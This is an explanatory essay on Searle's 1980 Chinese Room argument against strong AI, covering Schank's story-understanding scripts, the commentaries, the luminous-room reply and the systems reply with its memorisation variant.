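# Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) and the original Chinese Room argument

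## What Searle was arguing against: strong AI and programs that answer questions about stories

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a computer program is never enough by itself to produce understanding. His main example, now known as the Chinese Room, is a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, written in English, for exchanging symbols he cannot read.

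John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, published "Minds, Brains, and Programs" in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in September 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument has become one of the best known in recent philosophy. Crossref listed 2,992 publications citing the article by April 2024. The argument is general, but Searle aimed it specifically at a claim about minds that he attributed to artificial intelligence researchers, and at a family of programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories.

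### The vocabulary of the dispute

*Intentionality* is the property by which a mental state is about something. Beliefs, desires and intentions have it. For example, a belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle gives undirected anxiety and depression as states that lack it, because a person can be anxious without being anxious about anything in particular. The term is broader than the everyday word "intentional", which means deliberate. Understanding a story involves intentionality, since a reader who understands a story about a hamburger has thoughts about a hamburger.

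A program is a set of steps for turning some symbols into others. A thing *instantiates* a program when it physically carries out those steps, whatever it is made of. A chip can do this, and so can a clerk with a pencil. Searle calls the symbols *formal*, meaning only that they can be identified entirely by their shapes. The *syntax* of a system of symbols consists of these shapes and the rules for combining and exchanging them. Its *semantics* is what the symbols mean or refer to. Someone who knows no Greek but copies out a Greek sentence letter by letter is working with its syntax without knowing its semantics.

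By 1980, two ideas had made it tempting to say that a program has a mind. One was *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. A creature with no neurons could be in pain if something inside it played the same role. Likewise, if a program can reproduce the causal role of understanding, a functionalist has reason to say that a computer running it understands.

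The other idea is the *Turing test*, named after the mathematician Alan Turing. A machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. The test is attractive because nobody has to look inside the machine. Searle thought this was its flaw, since he held that two systems could both pass while only one understood anything.

### Strong AI and weak AI

Searle begins by distinguishing weak from strong artificial intelligence. *Weak AI* treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind that lets psychologists state and test hypotheses more rigorously. Searle has no objection to it. According to *strong AI*, the appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind" that literally understands things and has other cognitive states. On this view, its programs therefore do more than help to test psychological explanations, because they "are themselves the explanations".

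Applied to a program that answers questions about stories, strong AI comes to two claims:

1. The machine literally understands the story and provides the answers to the questions.
2. The workings of the program explain how people manage to follow such a story and answer questions about it.

Searle calls both claims "strong AI", but someone could accept either without the other. A program might accurately model how people follow a story and still understand nothing, just as a good model of digestion doesn't digest anything. Or a machine might understand stories in a way so different from the human way that psychologists could learn very little from its program. The Yale researchers turned out to be much readier to defend the claim that their programs explain human understanding than the claim that the programs themselves understand.

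The word "literally" matters because people also speak figuratively, as when they say that an automatic door knows when to open or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Searle says we talk this way because tools serve our purposes, and we extend our own intentionality to them. If Schank's computers understood stories only as the door understands its photoelectric cell, he writes, "the issue would not be worth discussing". He accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. He argues that the programmed computer understands nothing, like his car and his adding machine.

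Searle took the Yale programs as his example because he knew them best. He says his argument doesn't depend on their details and would apply equally to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which converses about a small world of toy blocks, to Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, and to any simulation of human mental life on a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

### How a script answers a question

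Readers hardly notice how much stories leave out. Searle gives two examples. In the first, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the second, the man is very pleased with the hamburger when it comes, and as he leaves he gives the waitress a large tip before paying his bill. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither story mentions eating.

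Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and his colleague Robert Abelson, a psychologist, gave their account of this ability in a 1977 book, *Scripts, Plans, Goals, and Understanding*. They proposed that people store outlines, called *scripts*, of familiar kinds of events. A restaurant script lists the roles (customer, waiter, cook), the usual objects (menu, food, bill) and the usual order of events, with branches for ways a meal can go wrong. Their group wrote programs that used scripts, including SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), which Richard Cullingford described in a 1978 Yale report.

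In simplified form, a program of this kind works as follows:

1. It translates each sentence of the story into an internal code that records who did what to what.
2. The restaurant and the order call up the restaurant script. The program puts the man in the role of customer and the hamburger in the place of the food.
3. It matches each event in the story to a step in the script.
4. Where the story passes over a step that lies between two matched steps, the program adds that step to its record, unless something in the story has sent it down another branch. A ruined meal and an unpaid bill belong to a branch on which the customer leaves without eating.
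5. It translates the question into the same code and looks for a match in the completed record.

| Step in the script | The burned hamburger | The pleasing hamburger |
|---|---|---|
| Customer enters | In the story | In the story |
| Customer orders | In the story | In the story |
| Food arrives | In the story, with a fault | In the story, with no fault |
| Customer eats | Left out: the program has changed branch | Added by the program |
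| Customer tips and pays | Ruled out by the story | In the story |
| Customer leaves | In the story | In the story |
| "Did the man eat the hamburger?" | No | Yes |

The program answers "yes" by default. The man in the second story might have wrapped up the hamburger and taken it home to his son, in which case the program's answer would be wrong. Most human readers would get it wrong too. Scripts were attractive as psychology partly because a program that uses them fills the gaps that people fill and is liable to some of the same mistakes.

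The program would still answer "no" for the first story and "yes" for the second if a programmer replaced the code for "hamburger" with an arbitrary squiggle throughout the script, the stories and the question, because every match would succeed or fail exactly as before. A supporter of strong AI has to say that the machine nevertheless understood the story. Searle tests this claim by imagining a man in a room who takes the computer's place, and asking what the man understands.

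### Did anyone believe it?

Searle names Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, as believers in strong AI, a view so extreme as he describes it that readers might otherwise suspect he made it up. A footnote explains that he is not saying Schank himself is committed to the two claims. According to Searle, Newell and Simon wrote in 1963 that the kind of cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as the human kind, and he says he likes the straightforwardness of this. The paper he cites is about their problem-solving program GPS, and its title describes GPS as "a program that simulates human thought". A supporter of weak AI could also use the word "simulates", so the case for counting Newell and Simon as believers rests on the stronger statement that Searle reports.

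Searle's other evidence that people held these views is of mixed quality. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle takes this as a literal attribution of belief, though "can be said to" could mean something weaker. He later quoted a 1977 textbook by Patrick Winston, who wrote that when people ask for the theory behind a program, the correct response is often that "the program is the theory". This is close to strong AI's second claim, that programs are themselves explanations, and a textbook is likely to reflect the ordinary opinion of its field.

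The commentaries that the journal printed with the article are better evidence, because in them AI researchers responded to Searle's own definition. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the "bold assumption" of many strong AI enthusiasts that a mind depends only on functional organisation. It follows that machines with no living parts might have the same kinds of experience as people, and Minsky wrote that this "seems fine with me". Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher of the University of Sussex denied that any existing program understood, believed or perceived anything, but claimed that further work could lead to a purely formal specification of a system that would. So strong AI had defenders in 1980 as a thesis about what programs could achieve in principle, though some of its sympathisers denied that it was true of the programs then running.

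In his commentary, Schank placed himself in the weak AI camp "with a will to move to the strong side". He agreed with Searle that no program his group had written could yet be said to truly understand, but he gave a different reason, that the programs were partial and unfinished. He also said that he did not attribute beliefs to thermostats, car engines or computers. He tentatively concluded that a program that functioned as if it understood would not really understand.

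Schank thought Searle was "clearly quite wrong" on the second claim. Psychologists had tested the notion of a script on people by studying how adults remember stories and how children recount familiar events, and Schank cited six pieces of work that he said supported it. He foresaw the objection that his group's theories, rather than its programs, provided the explanation, and he answered that the two could not be separated. He argued that understanding covers too much, in too much detail, for a theory written in English, and that researchers can find out whether a theory of it is even plausible only by running it on a machine.

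This is a reasonable defence of computer modelling, but it does not establish strong AI. If people do fill the gaps in stories from stored outlines, then the Yale group had learned something about how human knowledge is organised. Strong AI also requires that understanding a story consists only of matching symbols against an outline, and the experiments do not show that. Someone who believed only in weak AI could accept all the results.

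In his response to Schank, Searle wrote that they seemed to agree on many issues, with one small misunderstanding. Schank had taken him to be questioning AI as a whole, he said, when in fact he favoured weak AI, at least as a research programme. Searle was not sure that anyone could write a program that gave the right answers to questions about Chinese stories, and he said it would be a "great achievement" if someone did. His point was that understanding does not consist in running such a program.

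Searle gave a similar answer to Abelson's commentary. Abelson pointed out how hard it is to program a computer to simulate story understanding, which Searle readily granted. Abelson also argued that because people's own grasp of most things, including arithmetic, is very imperfect, they should be humble and give the computer "the benefit of the doubt" if it ever performs as well as they do. Searle replied that humility is no reason to think that running a formal program produces intentionality. Abelson's argument works best if understanding is a matter of performance, which Searle denied.

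### Publication and reception

Under *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*' system of open peer commentary, the editors send an accepted article to specialists and print their criticisms with it, along with the author's response. Searle's article runs from pages 417 to 424. The 27 commentaries, by 28 authors, fill more than three times as much space, and his response, "Intrinsic intentionality", begins on page 450.

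Most of the commentators disagreed with Searle. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, called the article "one of the wrongest, most infuriating" he had ever read. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later recalled in The New York Review of Books that he had called it "sophistry". The philosopher Richard Rorty compared Searle to a fundamentalist Catholic defending transubstantiation, the doctrine that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ. Rorty had no great sympathy for AI either, and suggested that the money spent on it might have gone to relatively cheap philosophers like Searle and himself.

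Searle thanked five commentators for adding support to his main thesis: Arthur Danto, Benjamin Libet, Grover Maxwell, Thomas Natsoulas and Roland Puccetti. None of them was an AI researcher. Maxwell, a philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, predicted the article would become a classic almost immediately and judged that it had shown the "total futility" of the strong AI route to genuine artificial intelligence.

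The neurophysiologist John Eccles agreed with Searle that it was high time someone discredited strong AI. But he also believed, with the philosopher Karl Popper, that mind and brain are distinct and act on each other, whereas Searle holds that the brain itself produces mental states. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had done much to develop the computational view of the mind, accepted Searle's central thesis that instantiating a program is not sufficient for intentionality, but disagreed with him about what else is needed.

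Searle ended his response by declaring that the Chinese room had survived its critics, and by wondering why so many people in AI still held to strong AI when weak AI was "challenging, interesting, and difficult enough". Two years later the journal printed another round of commentaries, and Searle (1982) replied in *The Chinese room revisited*.

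## The man in the room, and why symbols alone are said to carry no meaning

Searle suggests that one way to test a theory of the mind is to ask what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory describes. Strong AI implies that anything that runs the right program understands. A person who carried out a story-understanding program by hand should therefore understand the stories. Searle imagines doing this himself, with stories in Chinese.

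### The experiment as Searle first described it

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and isn't even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him how to relate its symbols to the other two batches and which shapes to hand back in response. He understands the rules, and he can follow them without knowing Chinese because they identify every symbol by its shape.

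He doesn't know it, but the people outside call the first batch a script (in Schank's sense), the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back "answers to the questions", and the English rules "the program".

The 1980 article doesn't spell out a rule, so here is an invented one as an illustration, with simple shapes in place of Chinese characters. Suppose that the first batch contains a card with four signs in a row: △ ○ ▢ ◇. The second batch contains △, ○ and ◇, but no ▢. A slip from the third batch reads ▢ ✕. The rule is:

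> If a slip shows a sign followed by ✕, find that sign on the card. If the signs on both sides of it are in the second batch, hand out ●. Otherwise hand out ◐.

The man finds ▢ between ○ and ◇ on the card, sees that the second batch has both ○ and ◇, and hands out ●. He has learned only where some shapes stand on a card. To the people outside, the card means that a customer orders, food arrives, the customer eats and the customer pays. They have told the man about someone who ordered, got his food and paid, and asked whether the customer ate, and the man has answered yes. If the customer had stormed out without paying, ◇ would have been missing, and the man would have followed the same rule and handed out ◐, which means no.

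A program that could answer any question about any story would need many more rules than this. Searle supposes that the programmers get so good at writing the rules, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. This assumption favours his opponents, since it grants them a far better program than anyone had in 1980.

Others had imagined people doing a computer's work before Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing described a "paper machine" in 1948, a program written in ordinary language that a person carries out by hand. He wrote one that played chess, which a person could operate without knowing the game. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and find out the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence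 into Russian. In Searle's version, one person does all the work and can report whether he understood.

### What the English questions are for

The people outside also give Searle English stories and ask him questions about them in English. He answers as well as any other native speaker, because he is one. Someone who only reads the answers would find the Chinese and English ones equally good.

Later retellings often leave this half out. Searle's 1990 version in *Scientific American*, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, has no English questions, script or story. In it, he has baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book, and he answers a question about his favourite colour without knowing that he has been talking about colours.

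The English questions serve as a control. The man performs equally well in both languages but understands only one, so Searle argues, against the Turing test, that understanding can't be the same thing as performing well. The comparison also lets Searle avoid defining understanding. Although understanding comes in degrees, he needs only one clear case of it, the man's English, and one clear case of its absence, the man's Chinese.

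The choice of Chinese matters too, as the psychologist William Smythe pointed out in his commentary. The internal symbols of AI programs often looked like English words or pictures, and people who saw them tended to credit the program with meanings they had supplied themselves. A reader who finds HAMBURGER in a printout, for example, thinks of a hamburger. Most of Searle's readers could not read Chinese, so the characters would not suggest meanings to them in this way.

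### A counterexample and a principle

Searle's argument has two parts. One is a counterexample to strong AI, which takes four steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is some program such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room could run that program.
3. He would not understand Chinese by running it.
4. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle argues that whatever formal rules the programmers choose, a human being could follow them without understanding anything, so a better program wouldn't help. According to Searle, Schank's computer has nothing that the man lacks, so it understands nothing in any language.

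Smythe doubted the second step. The man runs the program by reading and understanding instructions, whereas a chip reads nothing and is built so that its states change as the program requires. Smythe thought that a person who ran the program as a chip does, with the steps just happening in him, might be unable to report whether he understood. If he is right, the man's testimony is evidence about one way of running a program, and perhaps not about the way computers do it. Many more critics have objected to the move from the man to the machine because the man is only one part of what runs the program, an objection known as the systems reply.

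The other part of the argument explains why the man doesn't understand Chinese. Near the end of the article, Searle argues that running a program isn't enough for understanding because formal symbols "have only a syntax but no semantics". Strictly, he says, they aren't even symbols, since they don't symbolise anything. A computer that receives "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4", but it doesn't know that "4" means 4. The meaning is in the minds of the people who write the program and read the output.

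The counterexample could succeed without the principle, because one case of a program running with no understanding would refute strong AI even if nobody could explain why the understanding was missing. The principle is a stronger claim, since it covers every program and every mental state that is about something.

Searle says he has refuted strong AI's first claim, that the machine understands, because running the program is not sufficient for understanding. It follows that the program can't be the whole explanation of human understanding, but it might still be part of it. Searle admits he has "not demonstrated" that his opponents are wrong about this, but he thinks the example suggests that programs are irrelevant to his understanding of English, and he says nobody has given the slightest reason to believe otherwise.

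Searle was right to be cautious. Reading English doesn't feel like following rules about shapes, but people are unaware of most of what goes on in their heads when they read, so a program could be running there while something else supplied the meaning. His phrase "not the slightest reason" seems too harsh, though, given the experiments on scripts that Schank cited, even if they don't settle the matter.

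### The axioms of 1990

Searle later set out the principle as a short argument with numbered premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the argument appears in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*. The *Scientific American* article calls the premises axioms. Each line of the argument closely resembles a claim in the 1980 article.

| Wording in 1990 | Nearest wording in 1980 |
|---|---|
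| Axiom 1: "Computer programs are formal (syntactic)." | "the program is purely formal" |
| Axiom 2: "Human minds have mental contents (semantics)." | Intentional states are "defined in terms of their content, not their form" |
| Axiom 3: "Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics." | Formal symbols "have only a syntax but no semantics" |
| Conclusion 1: "Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds." | "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking" |

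The claims have hardly changed, but the man in the room plays a different role in the argument. In 1980 Searle uses the man to refute strong AI directly, and the remark about syntax explains why. In 1990 he uses the axioms to refute strong AI, and the man to support the third axiom. He says that the room "demonstrated" this axiom, but also that the axiom is "true by definition" at one level, and later in the article that he takes it to be a logical truth. If the axiom is true by definition, he doesn't need the room. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle comes close to arguing without it. He starts from the premises that programs are formal and that minds have content, and says it "follows immediately" that a program by itself can't constitute a mind.

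Searle's conclusion doesn't follow without the third axiom, and a definition can't establish that axiom in the sense he needs. By definition, a description of a symbol's shape is not a description of its meaning. But "heat" and "the motion of molecules" also differ in meaning, and physicists discovered that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules. The definitions therefore leave open whether a system with the right syntax could lack meaning.

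### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Searle in the same issue with *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they doubt that traditional AI will ever produce a thinking machine. But they deny that Searle is entitled to his third axiom, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Traditional AI was based on the hypothesis that the right arrangement of symbols, with the right connections to inputs and outputs, would produce the same mental states people have. The axiom assumes that this hypothesis is false. They say it already carries "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion.

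They illustrate this with an argument that someone might have made against the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

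Maxwell's critic supports the third step by describing a man in a dark room who pumps a bar magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch-black. Maxwell was still right. The room looks dark because the man moves the magnet about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly to produce waves that human eyes can detect. The critic found the third step obvious because he didn't know what light was. The Churchlands think that people now know equally little about meaning, and that only research can settle whether symbol manipulation produces it.

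Searle answers that the two cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical powers, and physicists could discover that these account for light. The 0s and 1s of a program, considered purely as symbols, have only the power to bring about the program's next step, so there is nothing left to discover about them. A real computer does have physical powers. His own hums and gives off heat, and he sees no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness as well. But then the hardware would be responsible, and according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter.

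This is a good answer to the few people who think that an abstract program has a mind. Most defenders of AI are interested in a running program, in which physical states cause other physical states in an order that the program fixes. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle considers only symbols with no causal powers and the physics of one particular machine. He leaves out the pattern of causes and effects that different machines share when they run the same program. If this pattern could produce meaning, the third axiom would be true of symbols on paper but false of working computers.

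Searle has a separate reason for thinking that the symbols mean nothing in themselves. The man might get bored and decide to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone at the window takes them for stock-market predictions. Searle says there is no limit to the interpretations people could give them. The restaurant card above has more than one. If △, ○, ▢ and ◇ stand for the first four floors of a building, the man has correctly worked out that a lift seen on floors one, two and four also passed floor three.

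McCarthy (1989), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, objected that this stops working as texts get longer. A message in a simple English substitution cipher generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters, and he was sure that Chinese would need no more than a few hundred characters. If someone decides that the character for "dog" means IBM, it must mean IBM every time, and the stock-market reading soon breaks down. The reader can keep that reading only by adding special rules until the rules are about as long as the text. McCarthy challenged Searle to take a page of conversation from a Chinese novel and devise a language in which it was a stock-market prediction.

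McCarthy is right that a long conversation leaves an interpreter very little freedom, and Searle's "no limit" is an exaggeration. But even if only one interpretation fits, the man in the room may not know it. Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, presumably has a correct reading, but nobody alive can read it. McCarthy also replied to Searle's claim that the system doesn't knowChinese, saying that the evidence that Searle knows English is no better than the evidence that the system knows Chinese. Searle doesn't think he needs evidence to know that he understands English.

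### Is it only an intuition?

Several of the 1980 commentators complained that the argument rests on intuition. The philosopher Ned Block wrote that it "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think", and that science can sometimes overrule such intuitions. John Marshall compared the belief that thermostats have no beliefs to the belief that tables are solid, which physics has corrected. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar complaint. Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a phrase he coined while discussing it with Hofstadter. He thought a different case could prompt the opposite intuition, that Searle would understand Chinese if the program controlled his own body.

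Searle replied that his ignorance of Chinese is "a plain fact about me", which was true before he imagined the room and remains true inside it. He allowed that someone could discover he was a competent speaker of Mandarin, but they would have to show that he unconsciously knew what a large number of Chinese expressions meant. He thought that people already know all the relevant facts about thermostats, whereas the inner structure of a table had to be discovered.

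He told Dennett that the example left out too much. If a rule says to pass the salt whenever someone holds up a certain sign, the man will soon guess what the sign means. But then he is learning Chinese by connecting a symbol with the world, and is no longer just matching shapes.

The reply is convincing about the man. The philosopher Larry Hauser has objected that someone can seem to himself to understand nothing and still understand unconsciously, but a man who can't say what a single character refers to is a poor candidate for unconscious understanding. But Searle also has to show that nothing else in the room understands, and that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does. He can't know either of these things just by knowing his own mind, so Block's complaint about "certain entities" still applies to the rest of the room and the computer.

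Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suspected that the intuition wasn't about intentionality. If the man ran a program that simulated undirected anxiety, which isn't about anything, it would still be hard to believe that he or the system felt anxious. Wilensky found it fairly easy to accept that a computer knows something, harder to accept that it believes something, and much harder to accept that it is in love or in pain, the states that involve the most feeling. If other readers react as he did, they may find the argument persuasive because they can't imagine the room having experiences, which would give little support to an axiom about meaning.

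### Simulated fires and simulated understanding

Searle also compares simulated understanding with other computer simulations. Nobody expects a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched, so he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He thinks people make an exception for the mind because they take it to be something abstract, separate from the workings of the brain. In 1990 he added that nobody expects to get wet in a pool full of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules.

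Wilensky answered that a simulation can share any given property with what it simulates, though it need not share them all. A storm simulated by spraying water from a hose, for example, will still get people wet. Whether a simulation of understanding actually understands therefore depends on what kind of thing understanding is. If it is a physical process like fire or digestion, a computer that copies only its logical structure will not understand, but if it is a logical or symbolic activity, copying that structure is enough. Writing a proof is clearly an activity of the second kind, since a computer that simulates a mathematician writing one, and gets every line right, has produced a proof.

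Searle can accept this, since a proof on paper is also a proof and paper understands nothing. But he denies that understanding the proof is like the proof itself. Wilensky thought that most people's intuitions supported his own view, because a computer simulation could fool them into thinking that it understood, whereas no simulation of photosynthesis would fool anyone into thinking that it had made sugar. This is weak evidence. People can check for sugar but can't observe understanding directly, so they would be easy to fool whether Wilensky or Searle was right.

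Chalmers's general rule is that a simulation of something is the thing itself when being that kind of thing depends only on how the parts are organised, not on what they are made of. The rule doesn't settle whether understanding is of this kind, which is what Searle and his critics disagree about. The fire and rainstorm examples show only that we can't conclude that a computer understands merely because it simulates understanding. Searle still needs the man in the room to show that it doesn't understand.

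The philosopher Jack Copeland accepts Searle's warning that a simulation can lack what the original has, and uses it to object to Searle's own argument. If the warning is right, we can't tell whether a system understands by checking whether a simulation of it does. Copeland thinks Searle forgets this when he argues about neural networks, which are systems of many simple connected units modelled loosely on brain cells. A man who works through a network's calculations by hand is only simulating the network, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the network would fail too.

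## The man who memorises the rules: does the whole system understand?

The man in the room needs a ledger of rules, stacks of Chinese symbols, pencils and scratch paper to answer any question. Many critics therefore agreed with Searle that the man understands no Chinese, but said that the whole system of man, rules, symbols and paper does. Searle called this the systems reply and labelled it "Berkeley" after the place it came from.

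The man does the job of a computer's processor, which fetches and carries out instructions one at a time. Nobody expects a processor by itself to know what a program is about, and a whole can often do things that none of its parts can. Donald Walter, a brain researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave the example of a heating system. Neither the metal strip in the thermostat nor the furnace keeps the room's temperature within limits by itself, but together they do. Similarly, Searle can see even though neither his retinas nor his optic nerve can.

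Searle's counterexample works only if nothing in the room understands Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply can therefore block it by showing that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands, without having to prove that it does. Wilensky made this point in his commentary and added that someone could accept the systems reply without accepting strong AI.

### Learning the rules by heart

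Searle answers by changing the case so that the man memorises the ledger and all the symbols, and does every calculation in his head. He can even work outdoors. In the restaurant example, someone shows him ▢ ✕, he recalls the row △ ○ ▢ ◇ and the signs in the story, and he draws ●. He still doesn't know that he has answered yes to a question about a meal. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand either, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

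Hofstadter and Dennett later objected that no normal human could memorise all the rules. Searle agreed but thought this irrelevant. It is irrelevant to whether the case is possible in principle, but it means that nobody knows from experience what such a man would be like.

Searle's inference has this form:

1. The man does not understand Chinese.
2. The system is a part of the man.
3. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

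Wilensky called this "just plain wrong". He pointed out that many systems can do things that the systems they run on cannot. For example, a computer's hardware may be unable to sort a list or multiply polynomials, although programs running on it can do both.

Searle can answer this example. Once someone has loaded the sorting program, the whole computer sorts lists, and the man who has memorised the rules is like the loaded computer. Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is harder to answer. Parts of the brain solve tensor equations that enable people to catch cricket balls, but most people who can catch a ball couldn't solve a tensor equation. Here a part of a person does something the person can't, so the third line doesn't follow from the first two.

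Searle could repair the inference by adding the premise that if anything in a person's head understood Chinese, that person would understand it too. This premise may be true even though the corresponding claim about solving equations is false. But several of the 1980 commentators denied the premise.

### Asking the system, then the man

Wilensky suggested settling the matter by asking. Someone hands the man a slip with "Do you understand Chinese?" written in Chinese. The man follows his rules and hands back a slip that means "Of course I understand Chinese! What do you think I've been doing?" The questioner apologises to the system. He then asks the man in English to put down his papers and say whether he knows Chinese, and the man says no.

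Searle replied that the first answer adds nothing, because the man attaches no meaning to the symbols on either slip. He is right that the slip doesn't prove understanding, since a recording could play the same sentence. But the example shows that there are two possible parties to ask, and that a "no" from one doesn't settle whether the other understands. Wilensky thought people confuse the two because the man is much more intelligent than his job requires. If a device that could only match shapes replaced him, few people would expect it to have the same abilities as the system.

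McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, called the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr Jekyll, after Robert Louis Stevenson's characters. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy claimed that Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". In Stevenson's story the two take turns with one body, while in Searle's case Hyde produces Jekyll by following a program that specifies Jekyll.

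In his 1989 letter, McCarthy compared the man who memorises the rules to an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out. Computers often run interpreters, and nobody confuses an interpreter with the program it is running. He called the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process Man2, and concluded that "Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't". He suggested that this seems strange because a human body ordinarily has only one such process. If bodies ordinarily had several, we might have to say that one of Searle's personalities wrote the article, while two others disagreed with it and nearly stopped him from posting it.

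Minsky thought ordinary minds are already somewhat like this. Different parts of a mind interpret, and misinterpret, what the others are doing, and people invent a single "self" to keep the picture simple. He supposed that the man and the Chinese process would each have their own experiences, perhaps on different time scales. Searle answered that even if some parts of a mind work without meaning, other parts must attach meaning to the symbols for there to be any understanding.

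### A mind he might not know about

Sloman and Croucher agreed with Searle that the symbol manipulation he described isn't understanding. If someone told the man in Chinese that his house was on fire, he would answer correctly and stay where he was. They held that a process counts as understanding only if it can interact with beliefs, motives and decisions in a larger system.

But Sloman and Croucher thought a program could specify that larger system too. If Searle faithfully carried out all of it, they claimed, mental processes would occur that he knew nothing about. He would have no more basis for denying this than for denying that another person had mental processes when given a purely chemical description of that person's brain. If the rules also made use of what he saw around him, the resulting "passenger" could even learn about Searle from his behaviour, while he remained unaware of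 it. In their view, Searle had assumed that no other mind could be based on his mental processes without his knowing.

In his response, Searle conceded that, for all he knows, another mind could rest on his mental processes in this way. This concession weakens the memorising case a great deal. Searle meant the case to show that nothing in the system understands Chinese, and his evidence was that the man doesn't. But if a second mind could be present without the man knowing, his failure to understand Chinese is evidence only about his own mind.

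Searle therefore needs another reason to believe that running the program wouldn't produce a second mind that understands. His reason is that programs have syntax but no semantics. But in 1990 he used the man in the room to support this principle. A critic who thinks the program creates a mind that knows what the symbols mean will not accept the man as an example of syntax without semantics. To persuade this critic, Searle has to establish the principle in some other way.

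### Searle's three objections

Searle complained that Wilensky and McCarthy had failed to answer three objections to the systems reply:

1. The Chinese subsystem attaches no meaning to its symbols. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" means hamburger, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".
2. The only motive for the reply is the Turing test, and whether passing the test is enough for understanding is the very point in dispute.
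3. If the Chinese subsystem understands, then so do all sorts of other systems with regular inputs and outputs, such as the digestive system.

Wilensky's answer to the first was that the man is the one aware of squiggles and squoggles. If there is a second mind, it needn't know that its thoughts depend on somebody shuffling shapes, just as people don't notice their neurons firing. When Searle describes what the Chinese subsystem knows, he is describing what the man knows. Wilensky seems right, though this doesn't show that the Chinese subsystem knows anything.

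Schank wrote that neither the man nor the hardware of a computer understands, and that the hardware of the brain doesn't either. He credited the understanding instead to the person who wrote the rules. Searle could agree, since he too traces the meaning to the programmers and users.

The second objection is fair against anyone who thinks that fluent answers prove understanding. It doesn't answer Wilensky's more limited point that the man's ignorance leaves the question open, a point he could make just to check the argument. It is also unfair to Sloman and Croucher, who expected a program to understand because of their theory of how beliefs, motives and decisions fit together in a mind. Under that theory, a system could give good answers and still not understand.

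Searle's third objection starts from the fact that almost anything can be described as processing information. At some level of description, he says, his stomach runs any number of programs. One reply is that a stomach takes in food, whereas the room takes in information. Searle answers that the Chinese is not information to the man either. The people outside treat it as information, and they could treat the food the same way.

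Someone could try to read digestion as a conversation, but they would soon run into McCarthy's point about ciphers, because they would have to keep adding rules to the code as the meals went by. People who read the slips as Chinese can keep asking new questions and getting sensible replies with the same dictionary. This difference in how the two systems are organised is a principled basis for telling them apart, although Searle says there is "no principled way" to do so. It doesn't settle whether such organisation amounts to understanding, but a supporter of the systems reply can use it to exclude stomachs.

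### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

Searle brought up McCarthy's remark that thermostats can be said to have beliefs because he thought that accepting it would ruin strong AI as a science of the mind. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in the sense that our children do, he argued, then minds are everywhere, and strong AI can't explain what distinguishes a mind from a liver. Real beliefs, he wrote, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He asserted, explicitly without argument, that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that contradicts this is false.

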